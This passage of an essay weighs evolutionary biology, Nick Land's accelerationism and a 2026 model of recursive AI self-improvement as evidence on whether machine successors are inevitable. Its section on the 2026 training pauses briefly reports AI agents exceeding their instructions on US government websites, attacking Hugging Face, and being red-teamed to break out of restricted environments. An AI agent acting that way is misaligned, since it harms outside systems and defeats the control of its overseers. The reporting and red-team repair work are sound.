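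Suppose 800 lineages start with a complexity of 0. At each step, half of those at 0 stay there and half rise to 1. A lineage above 0 is equally likely to move up or down by 1.

| | At 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Step 3 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |

The mean rises at every step only because the lineages at 0 cannot fall. One lineage in eight has reached 3. If its members could look back, they would see three rises in a row and might well conclude that something had pushed them upward.

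If we look only at the lineages with the highest values, we would see an apparent upward trend even without the wall. The lineages would spread equally in both directions and their mean would stay at 0, but one in eight would still reach 3. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a 2017 review, credits Gould with emphasising the mistake of watching only the leading edge of a spreading group.

Gould's main evidence is the success of bacteria, which have been the most common form of life since the earliest known fossils, about 3.5 billion years ago. Life remained almost entirely single-celled for the first five-sixths of that time. He adds that the usual sequence of jellyfish, trilobite, fish, dinosaur, mammal and human is not a line of descent, since trilobites, for example, were not our ancestors.

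The random walk shows that complexity could have risen without a drive, not that it did. The success of bacteria doesn't rule out a drive either, since a pressure that acted only on animals would leave bacteria as they were. The forum post *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* accuses Gould of misrepresenting his colleagues as naive believers in progress. That may be fair, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of the random walk. Testing for a drive requires measuring what happened to lineages that could have become either simpler or more complex.

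### McShea's tests

The biologist Daniel McShea devised ways to do this. He calls a trend "driven" if lineages are biased toward increase, and "passive" if the average rises without such a bias, as in the random walk. He and later researchers use three main tests:

- **The minimum.** If even the simplest members of a growing group become more complex, the trend is probably driven. If the minimum stays put, the trend could be of either kind.
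- **Ancestors and descendants.** In a driven trend, descendants are more complex than their ancestors more often than they are simpler. The comparison should use lineages well away from the wall.
- **Subgroups.** A wall makes the whole distribution lopsided, with a long tail on the complex side. If a subgroup far from the wall is lopsided in the same way, something other than the wall is probably responsible.

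The tests need a measure of complexity that doesn't favour humans from the start. *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea, 1996) counts the different kinds of parts in a system, or the different interactions among them, and ignores what they are for. This makes a wrecked car as complex as a working one, but it also allows for the possibility that humans are not especially complex. A researcher who instead measured whatever humans have most of would almost certainly find a trend with humans at the top.

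McShea first applied the ancestor test to backbones, because a backbone is a series of similar parts that can become more or less alike. Pobojewski reports in *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says* that McShea measured six dimensions of the vertebrae of about 30 modern mammals, including squirrels, giraffes and whales, and compared them with those of their ancestors. Most lineages showed no significant change in complexity, and the rest were as likely to have become simpler as more complex. Mammals have more varied vertebrae than fish, so complexity had risen, but apparently without a drive toward it.

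In 1996 McShea surveyed the evidence across animals and found no single pattern. The limbs of aquatic arthropods, such as crabs and trilobites, became more varied for roughly the first half of the past 540 million years and then levelled off. The minimum variety also rose for a while, which suggests a drive towards greater variety. The shells of ammonites and their relatives, extinct cousins of the squid, grew more intricate at first and slightly less so later. Colonies became more common among sponges and less common among corals. McShea concluded that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism".

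Newer studies give more support to driven trends. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (2019) examined the backbones of mammals and their extinct forerunners and rejected both a random walk and a steady long-term drive. It found that complexity changed in bursts, as if different groups had been drawn toward different levels. A 2023 study of 1,136 living species, *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, reported changes that are "both directional and sustained", which is hard to reconcile with McShea's first result. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* found a driven trend in the DNA of bacteria, Gould's chief example of life that stays simple.

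Gould therefore went too far when he suggested that evolution has no preference for complexity in any group. But these studies measured vertebrae and DNA sequences, not intelligence. As a warning, McShea cites a family of marine worms whose branching tentacles make them more complex than their relatives but no more intelligent.

### Crows, octopuses and the case for direction

The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks Gould exaggerated the role of chance. His evidence is convergence, in which lineages independently evolve similar features. *Evolution*, an article whose subtitle describes the subject as being as predictable as any other science, gives examples even among microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a rotating motor that drives a whip-like tail. Conway Morris argues that if a problem has only a few good solutions, evolution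 will keep finding them whatever route it takes.

Intelligence seems to be one of these solutions. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and some octopuses carry coconut shells to hide in. Neither inherited these abilities from an ancestor it shares with apes. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm. The paper also cites a survey that found no higher cognitive ability in humans without some precursor in other animals. The best biological evidence for a direction is that similar abilities appeared in brains built very differently.

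Crows, octopuses and apes did not evolve intelligence entirely independently, though. All three descend from animals that already had nerve cells and muscles and moved about in search of food. Their convergence suggests that intelligence is fairly likely to evolve once such animals exist, but does not show how likely such animals were to evolve. Counting only the clever species also leaves out the far more numerous lineages that had the same traits and never became especially clever, including hundreds of thousands of beetle species.

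Human technology has appeared even less often, since only one species has built a radio. Australia was isolated from other continents for more than thirty million years, and no animal that evolved there made fire. Someone who thinks evolution tends toward intelligence could reply that the first technological species may prevent a second. Mills and colleagues note that modern humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction. If so, our being alone reflects how we treat competitors more than how hard it is to evolve human intelligence.

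Neanderthal brains grew over the same period as those of our African ancestors, which is also evidence of a trend. The blog post *The inevitable social brain* (2010) infers that some common factor was at work. That is plausible, but the two were close relatives that both walked upright, made tools and lived in groups, so a pressure on them need not be a pressure on life in general. Body size also complicates the evidence. Neuroscience News' *Study Supports and Expands the Primate Brain Lag Hypothesis* (2026) describes Robin Dunbar's finding that in some primate lineages bodies grew first and brains caught up later, although some brains then kept growing beyond what body size would predict. In those lineages, brain growth was at first partly a consequence of body growth.

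Conflict between species could supply a more general drive toward intelligence. Beliefnet's *the accidental creationist* (2002), written by a long-standing critic of Gould, discusses the bombardier beetle, which sprays its attackers with a hot chemical mixture, and argues that evolving this weapon involved a small increase in intelligence. Gould accepts that predators and prey can push each other in a predictable direction. His example, however, is the crab's claw and the snail's shell, which both became stronger over time. A snail that can grow a thicker shell can protect itself without becoming more intelligent.

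### The major transitions

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified another possible direction in 1995. They listed eight major transitions in evolution, in which living things changed how they store and pass on information:

1. Copying molecules became enclosed in compartments.
2. Independent genes joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA and proteins took over the work of RNA.
4. Simple cells gave rise to eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus.
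5. Asexual clones gave rise to sexual populations.
6. Single cells gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
7. Solitary animals formed colonies with non-reproducing members.
8. Primate societies became human societies with language.

In several of these transitions, units that could once reproduce alone could later do so only as parts of a larger whole. Human liver cells, for instance, cannot live as independent organisms.

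The eighth transition on the list, language, is already disputed, which weakens the case for adding intelligent machines as a ninth. Mills and colleagues point out that people who learn to talk do not merge into a larger individual, so language does not belong in the same category as the joining of cells into animals. Biologists who apply this criterion strictly have to include the Portuguese man o' war, a floating colony that has nothing to do with human origins. McShea objects that no single standard of complexity covers the original list, except perhaps closeness to humans.

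Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time. The evolutionary transitions they described help explain how complexity rose in some lineages, but do not imply that another transition is coming. Most lineages never went through the later ones.

### Replaying evolution in flasks

Gould imagined replaying the tape of life, and he expected a different result each time. Richard Lenski's laboratory has come closer to doing this than anyone else. In 1988 Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor. Each day the researchers move a hundredth of every population into fresh broth, which contains a little glucose and more citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can revive the ancestors later.

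For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve *E. coli* populations used the citrate. Then one evolved the ability to do so, and its numbers increased sharply. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years it was still the only population that could use citrate.

In 2008, Zachary Blount and colleagues reported thawing samples from that population and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among about 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among a similar number descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations produced citrate users significantly more often. By about generation 20,000, some mutation had evidently made the ability easier to acquire, although that mutation alone did not let cells use citrate.

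This result supports Gould, but "contingent" has two meanings. As *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* explains, a contingent event can be improbable, or it can depend on an earlier event and be quite likely once that event has happened. The experiment demonstrates dependence on history. It is less clear that it also demonstrates improbability, because in 2016 another laboratory used conditions that rewarded citrate use more directly and obtained citrate users within about 100 generations. The twelve populations also adapted to glucose in similar ways. Intelligence could likewise depend on a particular history and still be common wherever that history occurs, but we cannot learn how often it occurs from bacteria in a flask.

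### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the age of the Sun that intelligent life is probably very rare. The Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion years, and humans appeared after about half that time. Carter could see no connection between the lifetime of a star and the time evolution needs to produce intelligent observers. He considered three possibilities:

1. Evolution usually needs much less time than the star provides. Then we should have appeared much earlier.
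2. It usually needs about the same time. That would be a strange coincidence between unrelated processes.
3. It usually needs much longer. Then most planets run out of time, and the few that succeed by luck will often do so late.

Carter chose the third. He proposed that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", which his later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time".

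Suppose a planet is habitable for a time T and evolution has to pass n very hard steps in order. Among the rare planets that succeed, the proportion that have finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ, and the average finishing time is T × n/(n+1). With one hard step, the successful planets finish on average halfway through the habitable period, which matches Carter's original figures.

But, as Lovelock recognised, the Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun fades. Mills and colleagues put the limit at about 5.6 billion years after the Earth formed. Humans appeared after 4.6 billion years, or 82 per cent of that time. If there were five hard steps, the last would occur on average after 5/6, or 83 per cent, of the time. The five popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion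 years and are fairly even, as expected under the model.

Mills and colleagues nevertheless doubt that any of the five was hard. Biologists often infer that a step was improbable because it happened only once, but other lineages may have taken it and left no trace. All plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. This long looked like a unique event, until researchers recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, against more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out long ago, nobody would have suspected a second case. The first lineage to take a step can also prevent others from taking it, by occupying the available living space or changing the environment so that the step is no longer possible. Oxygen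 from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

They also give a reason for the delay, where Carter could think of none. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Open fires need about 88 per cent of the present level. If the air took four billion years to become breathable, our late arrival is not evidence that evolution depended on luck.

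This weakens Carter's argument considerably, although Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted it. It does much less to show that intelligence was likely. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable environment removes an obstacle but does not cause anything to evolve. Animals lived in oxygen-rich air for about 400 million years before any of them made fire. They suggest looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets. If oxygen turned out to be common, the first two steps would seem easy, but we still would not know how often animals or minds follow, because microbes alone can produce oxygen.

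### What observers cannot infer from being here

Intelligence may have been very unlikely to evolve, even though it evolved on Earth. Imagine one universe in which intelligence evolves on almost every Earth-like planet, and another, equally vast, in which it evolves on one in a billion. Everyone who considers the question in either universe lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we can't tell which universe we are in from the fact that it evolved on ours. Similarly, a journalist who interviews only lottery winners can't estimate the odds of winning from the people she meets.

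Some philosophers disagree, holding that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more people exist. This would favour the universe full of minds. The problem is that this rule lets a cosmologist prefer a more crowded universe without making any observations of it.

The same selection effect applies to every step that our ancestors had to take. Gould himself overlooks this when he argues that life's origin was predictable because it began almost as soon as the Earth could support it. If observers take about four billion years to evolve from the first cell, they can appear only on planets where life started early enough, however rarely that happens. Octopuses are better evidence because we would exist whether or not they had become intelligent, and a second origin of life on another planet would be better still.

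### Lineages that lost their brains

Oysters descend from animals with heads but have none. Myxozoans, microscopic fish parasites related to jellyfish, have lost their nerve cells. The extinct goat *Myotragus*, which had no predators on the island of Majorca, evolved a brain about half the size expected for its body. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from Indonesia, had a brain about a third the size of ours. It may have descended from larger-brained ancestors, though researchers dispute this.

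We should expect these cases if brains evolve only where their benefits outweigh their energy demands. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. A parasite surrounded by food does better to use that energy to produce eggs. Gould suspects that ways of life favouring simplicity are as common as those favouring greater complexity. Nobody has counted them, but selection clearly does not favour brains in general.

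The evidence supports a driven trend toward complexity in certain structures, and several groups of active animals have independently become more intelligent. Neither tendency extends to life as a whole, and greater complexity does not necessarily bring intelligence. The case for a tendency toward machines is weaker still, because only one species has ever built them, and too recently to establish a trend. Even a law that animals always become more intelligent would not imply that they build their own replacements. Sutton's sequence from dust to design may describe what happened on Earth, but biology gives no reason to think it had to happen.

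Not every successionist needs to claim that evolution tends toward intelligence. Faggella could accept that consciousness arose by luck and argue that its rarity makes extending it even more important. But if consciousness is that rare, it would also be reckless to risk the only species known to be capable of deciding its future.

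## Whether technology and markets have a direction of their own

Technology and markets may be directed toward intelligent machines, even though natural selection is not. Land thinks modern capitalism has a goal of its own, which no person or government gave it, and Sutton thinks AI will succeed humanity whatever people prefer. Both claims depend on how anything can have a goal that nobody intended, and on whether people can still change technology's direction.

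### Ends without anyone who intends them

Saying that a turtle came ashore *in order to* lay her eggs sounds as if the later event caused the earlier one. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" so that his colleagues could describe such behaviour without suggesting this. Another biologist, Ernst Mayr, defended "in order to" in a passage quoted by the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, arguing that removing the phrase always leaves "a meaningless platitude", while keeping it leads to interesting research. Someone who says only that the turtle came ashore and laid her eggs has no reason to ask what would have happened to eggs laid at sea.

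Mayr also limited "teleonomic" to behaviour controlled by a program, such as the one in the turtle's genes and nervous system. A stone dropped down a well reaches an end state too, but nothing in the stone steers it there. Land makes a similar distinction. *notes on Teleology (with a nod to Nick Land)* (2014) quotes his remark that "Equilibrium is exactly a telos" (*telos* is Greek for an end or goal). He means the equilibrium of systems that regulate themselves, such as a thermostat, not that of a cooling cup of tea.

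When an open window cools a room, a thermostat set to 20 degrees runs the heating longer. Feedback explains how the thermostat maintains its target despite such disturbances, but it doesn't explain why the target is 20 degrees instead of 10, because a person chose that.

The philosopher Larry Wright tried to explain ends that nobody set. He thought other philosophers were too nervous about purposes, and in *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism* he mocked their assumption that "the smoke of teleological terminology implied the fire of sloppy thinking". In a 1973 paper he proposed that the function of a thing X is to do Z if

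1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Animals have hearts today because those whose hearts pumped blood well left more offspring. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, although nobody intended it. The thumping noise a heart makes is useful to doctors, but it is a side effect because it doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

Wright's definition is too broad. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose chlorine hose springs a leak. The gas knocks him out before he can mend it, so the leak persists because it releases gas. Wright's definition would therefore make gassing the scientist the leak's function, which is absurd. Later philosophers excluded such cases by requiring selection. On their "selected-effect" account, a thing has a function only if nature or people kept or copied it, in preference to alternatives, because of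 what it did, and the leak was never selected in this way.

It is harder to say whether a price system has a function than whether a heart does. When frost kills part of Brazil's coffee crop, the price rises, some people switch to tea, and farmers in Vietnam plant more coffee, without anyone directing them. Selection may have helped this arrangement spread. Soviet leaders in the 1920s and Chinese leaders after 1978 allowed markets again because state control was failing to supply enough food. Coordinating supply with demand is therefore plausibly a function of prices, even though no one designed the whole system. But prices coordinate the supply of whatever people with money want, whether that is insulin or cigarettes. So a market can have a purpose that nobody intended without moving toward machine intelligence.

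### Land on teleoplexy

Land argues for something more in *Teleoplexy*, a set of 21 numbered notes in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology. He begins by arguing that people notice the regulator before the thing it regulates. Biologists study adaptation, economists study central banks and diplomats study the balance of power, because those who benefit from stability choose the questions. For Land, the question "Which kind of future do we want?" typifies this habit because it assumes that people set the ends and technology supplies the means.

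Land thinks capitalism has reversed the relationship between means and ends. A mill owner might buy a steam engine to make cloth. His rivals buy engines too, so he has to spend his profits on a better one. After a few rounds of this, he is making cloth to pay for engines. Land attributes the complaint that means have become ends to a long tradition of opponents, which he calls the "Perennial Critique". He agrees with them that this circuit makes "the machine its own end", but he doesn't share their view that the reversal is a catastrophe.

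He then coins "teleoplexy" for this twisted kind of purpose. He describes it as an emergent teleology, "indistinguishable from natural-scientific 'teleonomy'", as a simulation of teleology, and as "indistinguishable from intelligence".

Land can use the comparison with teleonomy to answer critics such as Tuomas, who object that his singularity is teleological. He can say that he attributes no more purpose to capitalism than a biologist attributes to a turtle. This is a fair reply, though the word "simulation" weakens it, since something that only simulates a direction may not have one. Land's claim about intelligence is much stronger. A heart is teleonomic but can't think, so if teleoplexy is no different from teleonomy, he needs some other reason to call it intelligent.

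Another difficulty is that selection acts on populations, and there is only one world economy. Hearts acquired their function in populations of animals, some of which had better hearts than others. Firms are a bit like such a population, but the economy as a whole is not. Biologists raised the same objection when Lovelock first suggested that the Earth regulates its own climate, because no population of competing planets had existed for selection to act on. Land could answer that selection within a system can give the whole system a direction, as trial and error does when a person learns to cook. But then the economy's direction would depend on what markets reward, which is profit.

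### Why should intelligence be the thing that grows?

Positive feedback can explain why something grows, but that doesn't show it is becoming more intelligent. The same explanation works for debts, cities and epidemics. An unpaid debt of $1,000 at 7 per cent interest, for example, doubles about every ten years because the interest earns interest. After a century it is more than $860,000, but only the amount owed has changed.

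Bitcoin, Land's favourite example of a circuit that is both technical and economic, has the same limitation. Since 2009 it has grown until it uses more electricity than many countries, without becoming more intelligent. Higher prices attract more people to run the network's computers, which makes the network harder to attack. But the computers compete by guessing numbers until one guess gives a result below a target, and the chips built for this can do almost nothing else. As more computers join, the software lowers the target so that each guess is less likely to succeed, and the network still records a batch of transactions about every ten minutes.

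Land says that teleoplexy "correlates with" complexity, efficiency, intelligence and the dissipation of free energy, among other qualities, and that markets select for it through productivity and the value of assets. These qualities do not always rise together. An LED lamp gives as much light as an old bulb for a fraction of the power, so it is more efficient but dissipates less energy. Companies can also raise the value of their assets by buying competitors, without any improvement in technology.

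Land could reasonably argue that firms that forecast demand better or design products faster tend to beat their rivals, so they will pay for anything that thinks well at a low price, including machines. This probably explains much of the spending on AI. But markets favour intelligence, as natural selection favours animals' brains, only where its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. A landlord on a good street, or a tobacco company with addicted customers, can prosper without being smarter than its competitors. Markets favour machine intelligence in many industries because it is a means to profit, and they would stop wherever it became unprofitable. *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* connects Land's word "techonomic" with a game in which the players' moves change the rules, and in such a game what it takes to win can change too.

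### Hyperstition

Land's group used the word "hyperstition" for a belief that helps to make itself true. A bank run is a familiar example. If enough depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they take out their money and the bank fails.

Believing that a technology will advance is seldom enough to make it advance. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. Chip makers came to plan their research around his forecast, which he later revised to a doubling every two years. Their belief helped it come true, but only because it was physically possible to keep fitting more components on silicon chips. Governments have believed in fusion power since the 1950s and have spent heavily on it, but no fusion power station yet supplies electricity to homes.

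People can also make a belief false by acting on it. Programmers who expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 corrected so much software that few computers failed. Stories about machines that escape human control may attract investors to AI, but they may also alarm regulators.

### Causes from the future

Land also claims that the future acts on the present, which is uncontroversial if it means only that expectations affect what people do now. Share prices depend on what buyers expect, so he writes in *Teleoplexy* that values which do not yet exist "acquire a power of command" over the economy. A company that expects to sell AI services in 2029 borrows money and hires electricians in 2026. But it hires them because of an expectation its managers hold in 2026, which would have the same effect if it were mistaken. During the railway mania of the 1840s, British investors paid to plan many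 lines that were never built, so the lines themselves cannot have caused the investment.

*Trying to explain teleoplexy and retrocausality*, which its author describes as an incomplete understanding, offers another reading of retrocausality that needs no signals from the future. On this reading, once people had the number zero, double-entry bookkeeping, limited companies and global shipping, the resulting incentives pushed them toward capitalism, and each step left fewer alternatives. The end "already exists" because the present points to it. The author compares this to a proof by induction, in which the rest is contained in the first case. But a proof by induction also has to show that each case leads to the next, and Land's critics doubt that this holds for history. Twelfth-century China had paper money, printing, large ironworks and long-distance trade but did not go on to develop industrial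 capitalism.

Taken literally, causation from the future would mean that a machine intelligence in, say, 2060 is bringing about events now. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* explains that scientists try to do without agencies outside our experience and want their concepts to be testable. In the 1950s the philosopher Max Black described a way to test backward causation by waiting for the supposed effect and then preventing the cause. Today's data centres already exist, so if people now prevented the machine of 2060 from ever being built, it could not have caused them. Land would have to reply that people will never manage to prevent it. That reply assumes the machine's arrival is inevitable, so he cannot use causation from the future as a reason to believe that it is.

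### Does AI research drive itself?

Land expects capital to escape into an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers to find better algorithms. Each discovery may also make the next one harder. The feedback sustains acceleration if

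r × e × c > 1

where

- r is the return to research, measured as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- e is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point of AI capability;
- c is the number of points gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and they estimate c at about 6.5. So e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

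Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Early in that period, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15 per cent per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

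This conclusion is fragile, mainly because r is uncertain. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year when every part of training is included. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. But research effort may also be growing faster than in the paper's calculation, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

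Most of the laboratories' own figures, though more dramatic, do not measure the pace of discovery. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not mean more discoveries. A comparison of research decisions is more relevant. In April 2026 an Anthropic model's choices beat those of human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. But research also involves running experiments, which requires computing power.

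Rapid progress does not prove that AI research is speeding up its own progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback in which better AI speeds up AI research, and finds that progress can be fast without it, for example because baseline research productivity is high. The feedback can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and can stop being so as research gets harder. When laboratories share improvements, the feedback can be self-amplifying across the field even if it is not within any single laboratory. This resembles Land's idea of a process larger than any of its participants, but it also suggests that laboratories could weaken the process by keeping their discoveries to themselves.

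Cunningham and colleagues' calculation omits the loop that matters most to Land, in which AI earns money that buys more chips and data, which make better AI. They include this loop in a larger model but do not estimate its strength. They note that the laboratories' spending depends more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, so the loop relies partly on belief, as the theory of hyperstition would suggest. They also warn that AI progress might accelerate only on narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. In that case, a runaway process could produce an AI that is excellent at optimising algorithms but is not a superintelligence.

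### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was one of two leading AI companies that held back their own work in 2026. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its latest models in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. It was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed a cyberattack by its agents on Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

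The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators had found other weaknesses during an earlier review and have not verified the company's repairs.

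On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of building one, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces an extract in which he says that no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The delay is some evidence against the view that competition never lets a company slow down, though a reputation for safety may also be good for Anthropic's business.

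Neither company has proposed stopping permanently. Amodei called for an industry slowdown in September and again in November, but he considers stopping or pausing AI altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The US government has refused to order an AI slowdown. Donald Trump told reporters in September that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the refusal to rivalry with China and adds that Congress is too divided to act. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that Trump told a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of AI. But the government is evidently willing to restrict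 the technology when others would use it. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* points out that days before the summit, his administration had moved to restrict advanced chips in five countries so that Chinese companies could not use them remotely.

Trump's officials have imposed some supervision at home as well. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that in October a new task force told the laboratories to report incidents. In December six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is too early to know whether they will meet these deadlines.

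Land expected something like these pauses. In *Teleoplexy* he makes the "firm prediction" that modern civilisation will typically be concerned with "the controlled explosion", which people usually call governance or regulation. An 11-day pause to repair the fences fits that description. The pauses are consistent with his view, but they don't show that control must fail.

### Technologies that people restrained

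The closest precedent for the 2026 pauses comes from biology. In 1974, leading scientists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in California the following year. The moratorium made the technology safer but did not stop it, and genetic engineering grew into a large industry.

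Other restraints have lasted longer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of two baby girls. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, and no country has made the practice routine. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

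AI will be harder to restrain than gene editing, because many more people expect to profit from it. But it is easier to restrain than biological weapons in one respect, because the most advanced AI needs chips that very few factories can make and data centres that are difficult to hide, since they are so large and use so much power. Data centres are also difficult to build where the neighbours object. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Some of those developers have probably built elsewhere, but residents were able to stop the local projects without a world government.

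Rivalry between states is a more serious obstacle. American leaders say that if they slow down, China will overtake them, and Chinese leaders may reason the same way about America. If each side builds because it expects the other to, both will build, and everyone may conclude that nobody could have prevented it. The belief that the outcome was inevitable would then have worked like a hyperstition. Such a race would be very different from a law of technology, because people can negotiate with a rival who would also prefer to slow down. Condon reports that in September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, which is a small step in that direction.

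### Evidence for and against inevitability

Calling a machine successor inevitable means that it would arrive whatever people did within their power, which is a stronger claim than calling it likely. Nobody can rerun history to test the claim, but some findings would make it more believable and others less so.

| What to look at | Would count for inevitability | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
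| The supply of chips and researchers stops growing | AI progress keeps accelerating | AI progress soon slows |
| A leading company pauses for a year | Rivals reach the next level just as early as forecasters expected | The whole field falls behind the forecasts |
| Governments agree to limit the largest training runs | Enough developers evade the limit to make it useless | The limit holds for a decade, although breaking it would pay |

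The events of 2026 meet none of these conditions. The pauses were too short, no government limited training, and the supply of chips kept growing.

Land's position is less settled than his reputation suggests. In the 1990s he wrote that we would have to be stupid to think we could stop what was coming. In *Teleoplexy* he writes that it is "quite conceivable" that the singularity would be aborted, perhaps by people who want a friendly AI, and that companies and states could alter its course. This makes his theory easier to test, but he ends the essay by calling the process "Fate", which contradicts his view that people could abort it.

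The laboratories could supply much of the evidence about whether AI research drives itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Almost no public figures exist so far for what they spend on AI that does research.

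## The charge that technological change is treated as providence

In Christian theology, providence is God's guidance of events toward an end he has chosen. A believer can regard a plague or a lost war as a step toward something good, even if nobody can yet see how. Critics often accuse accelerationists and successionists of putting technology in God's place. Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, argues that technology leaders have an "eschatology", a set of beliefs about humanity's final destiny, that is shaping how AI develops. A Vox podcast on AI successionism discusses how the idea borrows from religious hopes of salvation and transcendence.

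Comparing an opponent's view to a religion can be just an insult, but there is a definite charge to be made here. It is that some accounts of technology keep the form of sacred history and drop God. Such an account has these features:

- History is certain to reach a particular end.
- Each stage ranks higher the nearer it comes to that end.
- The outcome makes up for whatever people sacrificed on the way.

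In the religious idea of providence, history is sure to reach its end because God is almighty, and that end is worth reaching because God is good. A writer who drops God needs other reasons to think that the end is certain and that it is good. The charge is that many writers on technology assume both without having found such reasons.

### Teilhard's Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, kept God in his account of evolution. His superiors refused to let him publish his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, which came out in 1955, the year he died. In it he argues that matter has taken increasingly complex forms, and that consciousness has increased with this complexity. Life spread over the early Earth, and thought then formed a layer over life as people filled the planet and exchanged ideas. He called this layer the noosphere. He expected it to draw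 together until all minds joined in a final unity, the Omega Point, without losing their separate personalities.

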